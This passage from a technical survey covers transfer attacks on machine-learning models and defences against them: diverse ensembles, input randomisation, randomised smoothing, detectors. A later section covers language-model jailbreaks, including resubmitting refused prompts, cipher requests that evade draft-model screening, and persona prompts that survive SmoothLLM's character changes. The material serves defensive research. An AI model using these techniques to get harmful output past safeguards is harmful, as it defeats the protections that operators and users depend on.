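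The failures of ordinary networks are far from independent, as one would expect if the networks learn the same fragile features. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ensembles of three, five and eight small networks on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, and all three ensembles had 0% accuracy under transfer attacks with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Mixing architectures hardly helps. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) report that five networks of the same design kept 8.6% accuracy under the most damaging transfer attack, and a mixture of four designs kept 10.6%. Defenders who want dissimilar members therefore have to train for dissimilarity.

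### Different second choices

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces the first of these methods, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). It trains all members to rank the correct label first but to differ in their predictions for the other labels. Given a picture of a dog, one member might rank "cat" second and another might rank "horse" second. An attack that pushes the first member towards "cat" might then leave the second member's prediction unchanged.

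To measure the disagreement, they delete the correct label from each member's list of probabilities, scale what remains to length 1, and put the resulting vectors side by side as the columns of a table M. The diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM)

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two members it equals 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between their vectors. If both put all their remaining probability on "cat", ED is 0. If one puts it on "cat" and the other on "horse", ED is 1.

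During training, Pang and colleagues add up the members' ordinary losses and subtract

α · H + β · log(ED)

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how spread out it is, and α and β are weights. They prove that the diversity term does nothing without the entropy term. Scaling the vectors to length 1 discards how much probability the wrong labels receive, so the ordinary loss is free to drive that probability to zero, and the best solution is the same as with no diversity term at all. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong labels, where members can differ.

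ADP reduces accuracy only slightly, but it constrains the predictions on training pictures, not how a perturbation changes them. Two members can have different second choices for a picture of a dog and still both switch to "ship" under the same perturbation.

### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi go after that movement directly, by training the members to have dissimilar gradients. They measure the similarity of each pair of gradients by its cosine and add to the training loss

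GAL = log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members

Gradient alignment loss (GAL) is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients, so training most strongly affects the two members that are most alike. It needs a slight change to the network because ReLU, the most common activation function, makes many gradient entries exactly zero, which leaves training nothing to adjust.

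A loss that encourages diversity among ensemble members was tested on five-member ensembles, against attacks computed on a separately trained proxy ensemble of the same size and design. With ResNet-20 members and a perturbation budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the loss raised accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 8.6% to 50.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. Ensemble adversarial training alone did better, with 65.9% under attack and 87.9% clean accuracy. Using both gave 71.3% under attack, so the diversity loss seems to have added about five points for a defender who was already training on transferred attacks.

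### Different weaknesses

The DVERGE method works with whole features instead of gradients at a point. Take a picture of a ship and an unrelated picture of a dog. For member j, the procedure looks for a slightly altered ship z whose activations in some layer match those of the dog:

minimise ‖f_j(z) − f_j(dog)‖², with ‖z − ship‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_j is the output of the chosen layer. The resulting picture looks like a ship to a person, but member j classifies it as a dog, so the alteration isolates the fragile features that member j uses to recognise dogs. The procedure then trains the other members to classify the picture as a ship. It repeats this with each member as member j, and picks a new layer for each pass through the data.

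Standard adversarial training would make member j unlearn the fragile feature. DVERGE lets member j keep it as long as the others learn not to depend on it, so clean accuracy drops only a little. Yang and colleagues found that 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member of a three-member DVERGE ensemble also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% for ADP and above 80% for two of the three members trained with GAL.

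However, low transfer between an ensemble's members doesn't guarantee protection against attacks from outside. A five-member ensemble trained with larger alterations had 79% transfer from one member to another, yet it kept 66.5% accuracy against outside proxies, compared with 57.2% for an ensemble trained with smaller alterations. When Yang and colleagues used only a late layer, transfer between members fell, but accuracy under outside attacks also fell, to 32.8%, compared with 50.7% for an early layer. They attribute the difference to early layers making each member more robust on its own. Some of DVERGE's success therefore comes from the robustness of individual members rather than their dissimilarity.

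### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains GAL's weakness mathematically. A gradient describes the loss only near one point. If its direction changes sharply as the image changes, two models whose gradients are perpendicular at the original image may be vulnerable to the same perturbation a short distance away.

The relevant quantity is smoothness. A model is β-smooth if

‖∇L(x₁, y) − ∇L(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β ‖x₁ − x₂‖

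for all pairs of inputs, so a small β means that the gradient changes slowly. Suppose an attacker moves a distance ε along the proxy's gradient, and the target's gradient is perpendicular to it. The linear formula predicts no damage. But the target's loss can still rise by as much as βε²/2 through curvature. A picture that a two-class target labels correctly with 95% probability needs a rise of about 0.64 before the target errs. With ε = 0.5, a target with β = 1 can lose at most 0.125 this way and stays correct. With β = 10, the loss can rise by 1.25, which is ample.

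Two models' decision boundaries can be perpendicular almost everywhere and still lie close together. For example, the boundaries could be two fine staircases climbing the same diagonal, with one running level wherever the other rises. Any input pushed well past one boundary would then be past the other too.

*TRS* gives bounds on the probability P that a targeted attack transfers, meaning that both models classify the original correctly and both give the attacker's label for the altered version. The upper bound is

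P ≤ (ξ_S + ξ_T) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + ρ_max)/2)) − βε²]

where ξ_S and ξ_T are the average losses of the proxy and the target on unaltered pictures, ℓ_min is the smallest loss either has for the attacker's label before the attack, B is the greatest length of any gradient, and ρ_max is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

With invented values of ξ_S = ξ_T = 0.1, ℓ_min = 5, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 1, the bound is 6.6% for perpendicular gradients and 7.3% for identical ones, so the cosine has little effect here. Keeping the gradients perpendicular but raising β to 12 increases the bound to 68%, and beyond about 13 there is no bound.

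The lower bound is

P ≥ (1 − α) − (η_S + η_T) − [ε(1 + α) + c_S(1 − α)]/(c_T + ε) − [ε(1 − α)/(c_T + ε)] · √(2 − 2ρ_min)

Here α is the probability that the attack fails on the proxy, η_S and η_T are the models' error rates, and ρ_min is the lowest cosine. Both c_S and c_T are based on the change in loss that the attack causes, adjusted by βε²/2 to allow for curvature and then divided by the gradient's length. c_S is the largest value over all pictures when the allowance is added, and c_T is the smallest when it is subtracted. As the gradients become more alike, the last term shrinks and the guaranteed amount of transfer rises.

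This second bound is weak. For two copies of one model, c_T can't exceed c_S, so the right-hand side is zero or less whenever c_T + ε is positive, even though any attack that works on one copy also works on the other. Both bounds also depend on extreme values over all possible images, which are hard to compute for a real network. The bounds are more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee.

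The resulting method adds two penalties for each pair of members. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients. GAL would reward a cosine of −1, but *TRS* argues that this makes the two models contradict each other, so the absolute value steers them towards perpendicular gradients. The second is the combined length of the two gradients at the worst point near the picture, which a PGD search finds. Keeping gradients short indirectly keeps a network smooth.

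An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the theory, though it used white-box attacks on the ensemble. An ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone kept 56.1% accuracy under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.02, but 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD with half that budget. This is a sign of distorted gradients. Shortening gradients only at the training images gave 15.7% accuracy under PGD, and the full method gave 50.5%. Shorter gradients also make each member harder to attack through any proxy, so, as with DVERGE, part of the benefit does not come from dissimilarity.

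### How the ensembles fared under attack

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the first three methods. They made 30 attacked versions of each picture using proxy ensembles of three, five and eight networks, and counted the picture as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. Then they repeated the test with proxies trained by the same method as the target. The table gives the results for eight members at a budget of 0.03, and a dash marks a test they did not report.

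| Training | Clean | Ordinary proxies | Proxies with the same defence | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | – | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

ADP gave no protection at this budget. Its accuracy was higher under white-box attack than under transfer, so Yang and colleagues suspect gradient masking. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken ADP and twelve other defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The one lesson they draw from ADP's failure is that the original tests had not optimised the attack well enough, for example because they ran too few steps. Their attack was white-box, so the transfer results are more relevant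 evidence against ADP here.

GAL fell from 39.8% with three members to 21.7% with eight, while DVERGE improved from 51.0% to 65.0%. But DVERGE lost half its protection when the attacker's proxies were trained the same way. As with PubDef, an attacker with the data could build such proxies from the public code.

TRS did better than the other ensembles at larger perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, *TRS* reports over 25% accuracy under transfer attacks for its own ensemble and less than 6% for every other ensemble it tested, including DVERGE.

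All these tests used undefended or matching proxies. Sitawarin and colleagues used more varied proxies in their PubDef test on CIFAR-10. Even with adversarial training, DVERGE and TRS were less accurate under attack (59.6% and 66.7%) than one adversarially trained model (68.8%), though their clean accuracy was slightly higher (87.6% and 86.9% against 85.3%). Half of the proxies had undergone robust training, which tends to make attacks work better on defended targets. That may be why DVERGE lost its advantage over adversarial training.

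On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with TRS scoring 39.1% and the single model 32.8%, but the single model's score may be too low because the proxies appear to include it. DVERGE failed to train properly on this dataset, reaching only 6.3% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore the fairest comparison available, and there several models trained to differ did no better than a single good model.

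### The cost of several models

An ensemble of eight models needs eight times the memory and computation of one member for every input. Training also takes longer. On one graphics card, Yang and colleagues needed 1.0 hour to train three small networks normally, 2.0 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training. For methods that compare every pair of members, computation grows quickly with ensemble size, since three members form 3 pairs and eight form 28. Sitawarin and colleagues found it too computationally demanding to train DVERGE or TRS with adversarial training on ImageNet.

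A defender with enough computing power for an ensemble could use it for one larger network instead. Adversarial training in particular works better with larger networks, so a defender should choose an ensemble for security only if it beats a single model that uses the same total computing power.

Later research has tried to reduce the computation required. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes methods that train on faster but weaker attacks and enforce diversity in the members' internal representations, and *LOTOS* (2024) makes members differ layer by layer. Training on weaker attacks warrants caution because training on single-step attacks once produced models that only looked robust.

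### Attacking several proxies at once

A proxy ensemble exploits what its members have in common. Let every model's gradient again have a shared part and a private part, and let c be the shared fraction of its squared length. An attacker who averages the gradients of N proxies keeps the shared part whole, while the private parts largely cancel. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's is

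cos θ = c / √(c + (1 − c)/N)

With c = 0.2, one proxy gives 0.2, four give 0.32 and twenty give 0.41, approaching a limit of √0.2, or about 0.45. A required budget of 1.6 with one proxy would fall to about 0.8 with twenty. Extra proxies therefore help a good deal at first, then less and less, and not at all if c is zero.

The same model explains why an ordinary defensive ensemble is easy to fool. Averaging the members' answers also cancels the components specific to each member and leaves the component they share, which is what the attacker has found.

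Attacking several proxies doesn't by itself cancel the gain from dissimilar members. If an ensemble's N members were perpendicular, an attack could have at most 1/√N of its full effect on all of them at once, or 58% with three members, however many proxies the attacker used to find it. The attacker could make up the difference with a budget √N times as large, or less if fooling a bare majority is enough. The limit fails if the members aren't smooth.

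Kariyappa and Qureshi found that proxy ensembles produced more transferable attacks than single proxies, and they used one in their tests. GAL's 50.0% accuracy and DVERGE's 65.0% were both measured against proxy ensembles. Giving the proxies the same training, rather than adding more of them, did the most harm to DVERGE. However, none of these proxy ensembles had more than eight members, and attacks on ensemble adversarial training improved greatly when the number of proxies rose from four to twenty.

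### Ensembles of language models

These training methods don't apply directly to chatbots because they depend on small changes to pixel values. An ensemble also can't average paragraphs of text the way it averages probabilities. But a group of language models could vote on whether to answer, and the safest rule would be to answer only if the vote is unanimous.

The protection an ensemble gives again depends on how much its members' weaknesses overlap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, reports that the most transferable attack it tested succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. If three models failed independently at that rate, the attack would get past all of them about 8% of the time. The survey suggests that their failures are not independent, because different models share regions where safety training has little effect. A single overcautious member could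 also block a harmless request.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) considers the opposite strategy, which relies on models failing together. It describes a jailbreak written for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters that also drew an unsafe answer from OPT, a model with 125 million. A service could run each prompt through small models first and block it if their answers are harmful. These models don't need to resist jailbreaks, because their harmful answers reveal the attack. An attacker who knew of this defense would look for prompts that only a large model can follow, such as requests in a cipher.

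"Ensemble" can also mean a combination of defences around a single model. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such combinations on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. Some made the model safer, and others improved the balance between safety and helpfulness. Combining defences takes less compute than running several models, but every defence still protects the same model, with the same weaknesses.

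## Randomised inputs and randomised models

A target can randomise how it handles each input, for example by resizing the picture by a random amount, adding random noise, or passing the picture to one of several models picked at random. Let T_r be the version of the target used when the random choice is r. Even an attacker who knows the whole procedure can't know r in advance.

Randomisation prevents an attacker from knowing which version of a model will process an input, but it doesn't protect against errors that all the versions share. Suppose a target has ten equally likely versions. A picture that fools three of them succeeds 30% of the time, and a picture that fools all ten always succeeds.

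Randomness is least useful against the inputs that transfer best. A picture made on the proxy that fools one randomised version of the target is likely to fool most of the others. Such pictures usually transfer because the proxy and the target learned the same fragile patterns, and two versions of one target tend to have more in common with each other than with the proxy.

### Random resizing and padding

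Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The first enlarges a 299-by-299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 by 330. The second places the enlarged picture at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. Together, the steps have 12,528 possible results. The defence needs no retraining, and four networks that had classified all the test pictures correctly still got 97.3% to 99.3% right with these steps added.

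The defence looked strongest against multi-step attacks. One such attack, computed on Inception v3 without randomisation, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. With randomisation added, the network classified 96.9% of the same attacked pictures correctly. Against a single-step attack with a budget of 10/255, randomisation raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

The first result was due more to the fragility of the attack than to unpredictability. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues enlarged every picture from 330 to 331 pixels a side, without any randomness, and accuracy under the same many-step attack was 97.8%. That attack makes a very small change, just enough to fool one network, so almost any disturbance undoes it. Attackers who rely on transfer use the whole perturbation budget, which leaves them more margin.

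For the 2017 NIPS competition, Xie and colleagues put the random steps in front of Tramèr and colleagues' published network. This raised the network's score across 156 attacks from 77.3% to 92.4%, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) lists the entry in second place. The entry averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image, so some of the gain may have come from the averaging.

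### Averaging over the random choices

Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the random steps. They optimised pictures against 21 of the possible patterns at once, which reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8% in the worst case. An attacker doesn't need to attack all 12,528 patterns, which they called "computationally impossible", because the attacker only has to raise the average loss over the patterns and can estimate it from a small random sample.

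This method is called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

E_r[L(T_r(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where E_r is the average over the random choices. At each step, the attacker draws n choices, computes the gradient for each, and moves along

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(T_rᵢ(x + δ), y)

An attacker can get most of the benefit of averaging gradients from a few random draws. Suppose again that every gradient has a shared part and a private part, and that among versions of one network the shared part makes up 60% of the squared length. The gradient from one draw then has a cosine of 0.6 with the gradient of a version the attacker hasn't sampled. Averaging ten draws raises the cosine to 0.6/√(0.6 + 0.4/10) = 0.75, and no number of draws can raise it above √0.6, or about 0.77, so sampling the other 12,518 patterns would add little.

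Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the method to fool classifiers through a camera, where angle and lighting change from one photograph to the next. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures so that Inception v3 would give each a particular wrong label. It did so 96.4% of the time on average under random rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and brightness changes. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

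A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the method to attack random resizing and padding, reducing accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the target misclassified the input ten times out of ten, so lucky draws can't explain the result.

That attack was white-box, but a transfer attacker can average over random changes in the same way, using the proxy S in place of the target T, without knowing exactly which changes the target makes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that there are few common ways to preprocess an input, so attackers can approximate the target's preprocessing.

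### Random resizing as an attack

The five researchers who designed random resizing and padding soon worked with two colleagues to use it to make attacks transfer better. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture before half of the gradient steps on the proxy. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions no longer reliably raises the proxy's loss, so the attack produces one that depends less on them.

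When attacks built on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, random resizing raised the success rate of a many-step attack from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding momentum raised it to 63.9%, compared with 36.6% for momentum alone. An enhanced version averaged 73.0% against the leading defences and official baselines from the 2017 competition, 6.6 points above the winning attack. With Inception v3 as the only proxy, random resizing succeeded much less often against networks with ensemble adversarial training, fooling them 7.0% to 14.3% of the time.

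Liu and colleagues describe an attack that randomly transforms its input as an implicit ensemble, in which each transformation turns a single proxy into a slightly different model. A defender who randomises inputs does the same to the defended model, and the attacker can average over the proxy's results before submitting anything.

Random resizing doesn't help the attacker with every proxy. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, attacked four ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Random resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the proxy was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the proxy was adversarially trained. They suggest, only as a candidate explanation, that an ordinary model's gradients are noisy and improve when averaged over resized images, while an adversarially trained model's gradients are already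 steady and resizing mostly distorts them. The effect nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100.

Many attack programs randomly resize inputs by default. Anyone who tests a defence with an adversarially trained proxy and leaves this setting on will overestimate how robust the target is.

### Larger sets of transformations

Raff and colleagues (2019) tried to defeat averaging by greatly increasing the number of possibilities. Their defence, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), picks several image transformations, such as JPEG compression, noise, zooming and colour changes, and applies them in random order with random settings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that choosing k of n transformations in order gives n!/(n − k)! sequences. Choosing five from 30 gives 17,100,720, before counting the settings. Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of adversarial training,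 but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that they tested no black-box attacks.

The error in an attacker's estimate of the average gradient depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker samples. It hardly depends on how many sequences of transformations exist, so having many sequences does little to hinder the attacker. Similarly, a pollster needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. Transformations that make the gradients vary a lot do slow the attacker down, but they may also damage the picture.

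In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and tested it on ten ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Raff and colleagues had attacked BaRT by approximating the gradient of each transformation with a small neural network. The rebuilt defence kept 52.3% accuracy against an attack using that approximation, but only 25.2% against one using exact gradients wherever a transformation had one.

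Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned their own version of the defence to be as robust as possible, using only transformations with exact gradients. Ordinary expectation over transformation reduced its accuracy from 89.0% on clean inputs to 70.8%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 6.3%, while a model with standard adversarial training kept 37.1%. They designed the stronger attack partly by treating the defence as an infinite ensemble of models, in which the attacker optimises on some members and needs the result to transfer to the rest. One component of the attack was a published technique for improving transfer between separate networks.

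*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes BaRT more favourably, as one of the few defences that still show robustness to attacks designed specifically for it. An accuracy of 25.2% fits that description, because an undefended network keeps 0%, but adversarial training achieves a higher accuracy. All the accuracies from the rebuilt defence are for white-box attacks, so they don't show how well it would resist an attacker limited to public proxies.

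### Choosing a model at random

A defender with several models can pick one at random for each input instead of having them all vote, which takes only as much computation as running a single model. For each input, the attack's chance of success is the share of models it fools, so the expected accuracy is the average of the models' accuracies.

If an attack fools each of three models on 30% of pictures, it succeeds 30% of the time against a defence that picks one of the models at random, however their failures overlap. Against a majority vote, it could succeed anywhere from 0% to 45% of the time, depending on the overlap. Choosing at random therefore protects the owner from a success rate above 30% but gives up the chance of a lower one.

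Choosing randomly among models is most useful when the attacker must commit to one attack and different attacks fool different models. The simple PubDef game met both conditions, but a single model trained on all the attacks still did better than the random mixture. If a transferred image fools every model in the set, as often happens with ordinary networks, the choice makes no difference, so random choice needs dissimilar models just as much as voting does.

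### Randomised smoothing

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason to use it. Randomised smoothing, from Cohen and colleagues (2019), has such a reason, because it uses noise to prove that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer.

The smoothed model adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies many noisy copies of the picture, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer can't change for any perturbation whose straight-line length is below

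R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, and σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof works because the noise blurs the attacker's change. Moving the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Most noisy copies that the attacker's picture could produce are ones that the original could have produced too. In the worst case, where the model's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move, the probability of the original label falls to

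Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the example, a move of d = 0.2 can lower the label's share from 90% to no less than Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 68%, so the label keeps its majority. At d = 0.32 the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The formula does not depend on any gradient, proxy or attack algorithm. It covers every perturbation shorter than R, including transferred ones, regardless of which public models the attacker used, how many they combined, or whether those models were public when the owner deployed the target. PubDef and the ensemble defences have no comparable guarantee against new proxies.

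R is small. An attack that changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has a length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than five times the radius in the example. On ImageNet, changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, or 19 times the radius. To cover the CIFAR-10 attack with p_A still at 0.9, the owner would need σ = 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could reach 90% on such noisy pictures. A perturbation longer than R may still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

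Computation also limits the radius the owner can certify. The owner doesn't know p_A exactly and has to estimate it from noisy copies. Even if all n copies get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). With 100 copies, this bound is 0.933, and the largest radius the owner can certify at σ = 0.25 is about 0.38. Using 100,000 copies takes a thousand times as much computation and raises the bound to 0.99993 and the radius to about 0.95, which is two and a half times as large.

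### Repeated submissions

Randomness gives the attacker a new chance each time. Suppose a transferred picture fools 5% of a target's random versions. If the attacker submits the same picture 50 times and the target makes a fresh choice for each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.077 = 0.923

or about 92%. Against a target without randomness, the picture either works or doesn't, and sending it again achieves nothing. If 5% of an attacker's pictures fool such a target, 5% still do after 50 submissions each.

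An attacker can attack a randomised target by submitting the same input repeatedly until the target misclassifies it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the target classifies an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which falls towards zero as N grows unless p is 1. The attacker needs no gradients or confidence scores, because the label alone shows when the input has worked.

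Choosing a model at random for each submission has the same weakness as randomising inputs. A picture that fools a third of the models has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five submissions. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually reach the model that each picture fools most easily, so a system that chooses at random can be less secure than any one of its models alone.

Resubmitting the same picture works less well if the target takes a majority vote over several random versions of the model. If a picture fools 5% of versions and the target votes over five per submission, each submission succeeds 0.12% of the time, and at least one of 50 submissions succeeds about 6% of the time. Voting helps much less with pictures that fool nearly half the versions. When Lucas and colleagues tested randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with 100 noisy copies per answer, it still lost accuracy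 as the attacker resubmitted, though a variant that used the same noise patterns for every input did not.

Fixing the noise also reduced robustness only slightly under white-box attack, and not at all with about five or more noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing works by combining the model's answers on many pictures near the original, and that unpredictability adds nothing. Their evidence is less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating among three patterns restored it to 88%. Fresh noise may prevent some errors in DiffPure, or it may only make the attacker's gradients harder to use, which would not hinder a transfer attacker.

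Fixing the noise gives up some protection against query-based attacks, because randomness slows them, as the noise added to PubDef did. The best choice depends on which attacker the owner expects. A target that locks out a user after one failure can use fresh randomness safely, but one that accepts unlimited uploads from anonymous accounts probably can't. An owner could try to get the benefits of both by choosing the noise from a secret function of the picture, so that the same picture always gets the same noise. However, the attacker could get new noise by changing one colour value by a single step.

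Chatbots usually face the retry problem even without a randomised defence, because they pick their words partly at random. A user who receives a refusal can send the same prompt again and may get a harmful answer, as the repeated answers collected by Angell and colleagues showed.

### Random changes to prompts

SmoothLLM (Robey and colleagues, 2023) adapts smoothing to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge classifies each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The method is best suited to defending against computed suffixes like those GCG produces.

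A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a suffix has 100 characters, the defence changes each with probability 5%, and the suffix fails if two or more change. It survives in a given copy with probability

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037

so 3.7% of copies draw a harmful answer. With five copies, the chance that at least three do is about 0.05%. It doesn't matter whether the attacker computed the suffix on the target or on a public proxy, because the defence relies on the suffix being fragile and not on where it came from.

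The defence's reliance on fragile suffixes is also its weak point. As with pictures, an attacker can average over random character changes on the proxy to look for a suffix that survives them. The calculation above assumes that two changed characters are enough to disable the suffix, so it would no longer apply. Running five copies also takes five times the computation, and random character changes can spoil legitimate prompts that contain code, names or numbers.

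Attacks that work through the meaning of a prompt are a more basic problem. A prompt that asks the model to play a persona still makes sense with a twentieth of its characters wrong. Suppose each altered copy of such a prompt independently has an 80% chance of drawing a harmful answer. A majority of five copies will then draw harmful answers 94% of the time, so the vote makes the attack more reliable. Persona prompts also transfer better than requests hidden in a cipher, which a few wrong characters can ruin. Character changes are therefore least effective against the jailbreaks that transfer best from a public proxy.

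Randomly rewording the prompt would disrupt exact strings more thoroughly, but it has the same problem, because the rewording must preserve what honest users mean and so will tend to preserve what the attacker means too. Defences that work inside the model can have a similar problem. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that an attack that reframes the request succeeded 42% of the time on their defended Llama 3 model, compared with 50% on the undefended one.

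## Detecting and filtering transferred attacks

Training, ensembles and randomisation are meant to make the target answer an altered input correctly, whereas a detector only has to recognise the attack. The owner can then withhold the answer, ask a person to review the input, or close the account.

A detector can examine one input by itself, compare an input with earlier ones, or examine what the target produces.

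### Examining one input at a time

Adversarial perturbations are often delicate, and feature squeezing uses this to expose them. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the target on the submitted picture and again on a simplified copy, which has fewer shades of each colour or smoother transitions between neighbouring pixels. They flag the picture if

‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁ > τ

Here s(x) is the simplified copy, p is the target's list of label probabilities, the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, and τ is a threshold. If the target gives the submitted picture 5% for "dog" and 95% for "cat", but gives the copy 90% and 10%, the score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7 out of a possible 2. The method caught 85% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when it combined several kinds of simplification, while flagging about 5% of unaltered pictures.

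The method works only if simplifying the picture undoes the attack. Suppose the simplified copy has eight shades of each colour, about 36 steps apart, and the original values are spread evenly between them. If the attack shifts each value by 8 steps, about 78% of the values still round to the same shade, so their shift disappears. In the other 22%, rounding enlarges the shift to 36 steps. The average shift is still about 8 steps, so a classifier that adds up thousands of values along a fragile pattern gets nearly the same total from the copy. It then makes the same mistake on both images, and the method misses the attack because the two answers agree.

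Attacks that only just fool a model have less margin, which makes them easier to detect. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught every example from an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, but only 69% from PGD and 33% from a single-step attack. Attackers who rely on transfer use the whole perturbation budget, so their images probably resemble the ones that feature squeezing misses.

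An attacker who knows about the check can prepare for it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports pictures that a model misclassified the same way with and without squeezing, so the score stayed below the threshold. As with random resizing, a transfer attacker could include squeezing when attacking the proxy.

Other detectors look for statistical differences between adversarial and ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Some of the supposed differences came from the choice of test pictures. One detector relied on adversarial digits varying in ways that ordinary handwritten digits almost never do. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit, where the attacks had left faint marks, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector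 flagged pictures that produced internal activations unusual for their label, but in 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the adversarial version looked more typical than the original.

Many transfer attackers won't know which detector the target uses, so the results for attackers without that knowledge are the most relevant here. Several detectors did badly even against these attackers. One had to flag 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, and another caught 81% while flagging 28%. A detector that randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answer varied did much better, catching 95%, until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for it.

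An attacker who knows the type of detector can train a copy and use it to make pictures that also fool the original. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers with an extra label for adversarial pictures, each on half of the data, and attacked one with pictures made on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as between two undefended classifiers, and the average change to the picture was only 4% larger.

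### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to expect such failures. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every picture within ε of it, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

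Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255. The classifier works in two steps:

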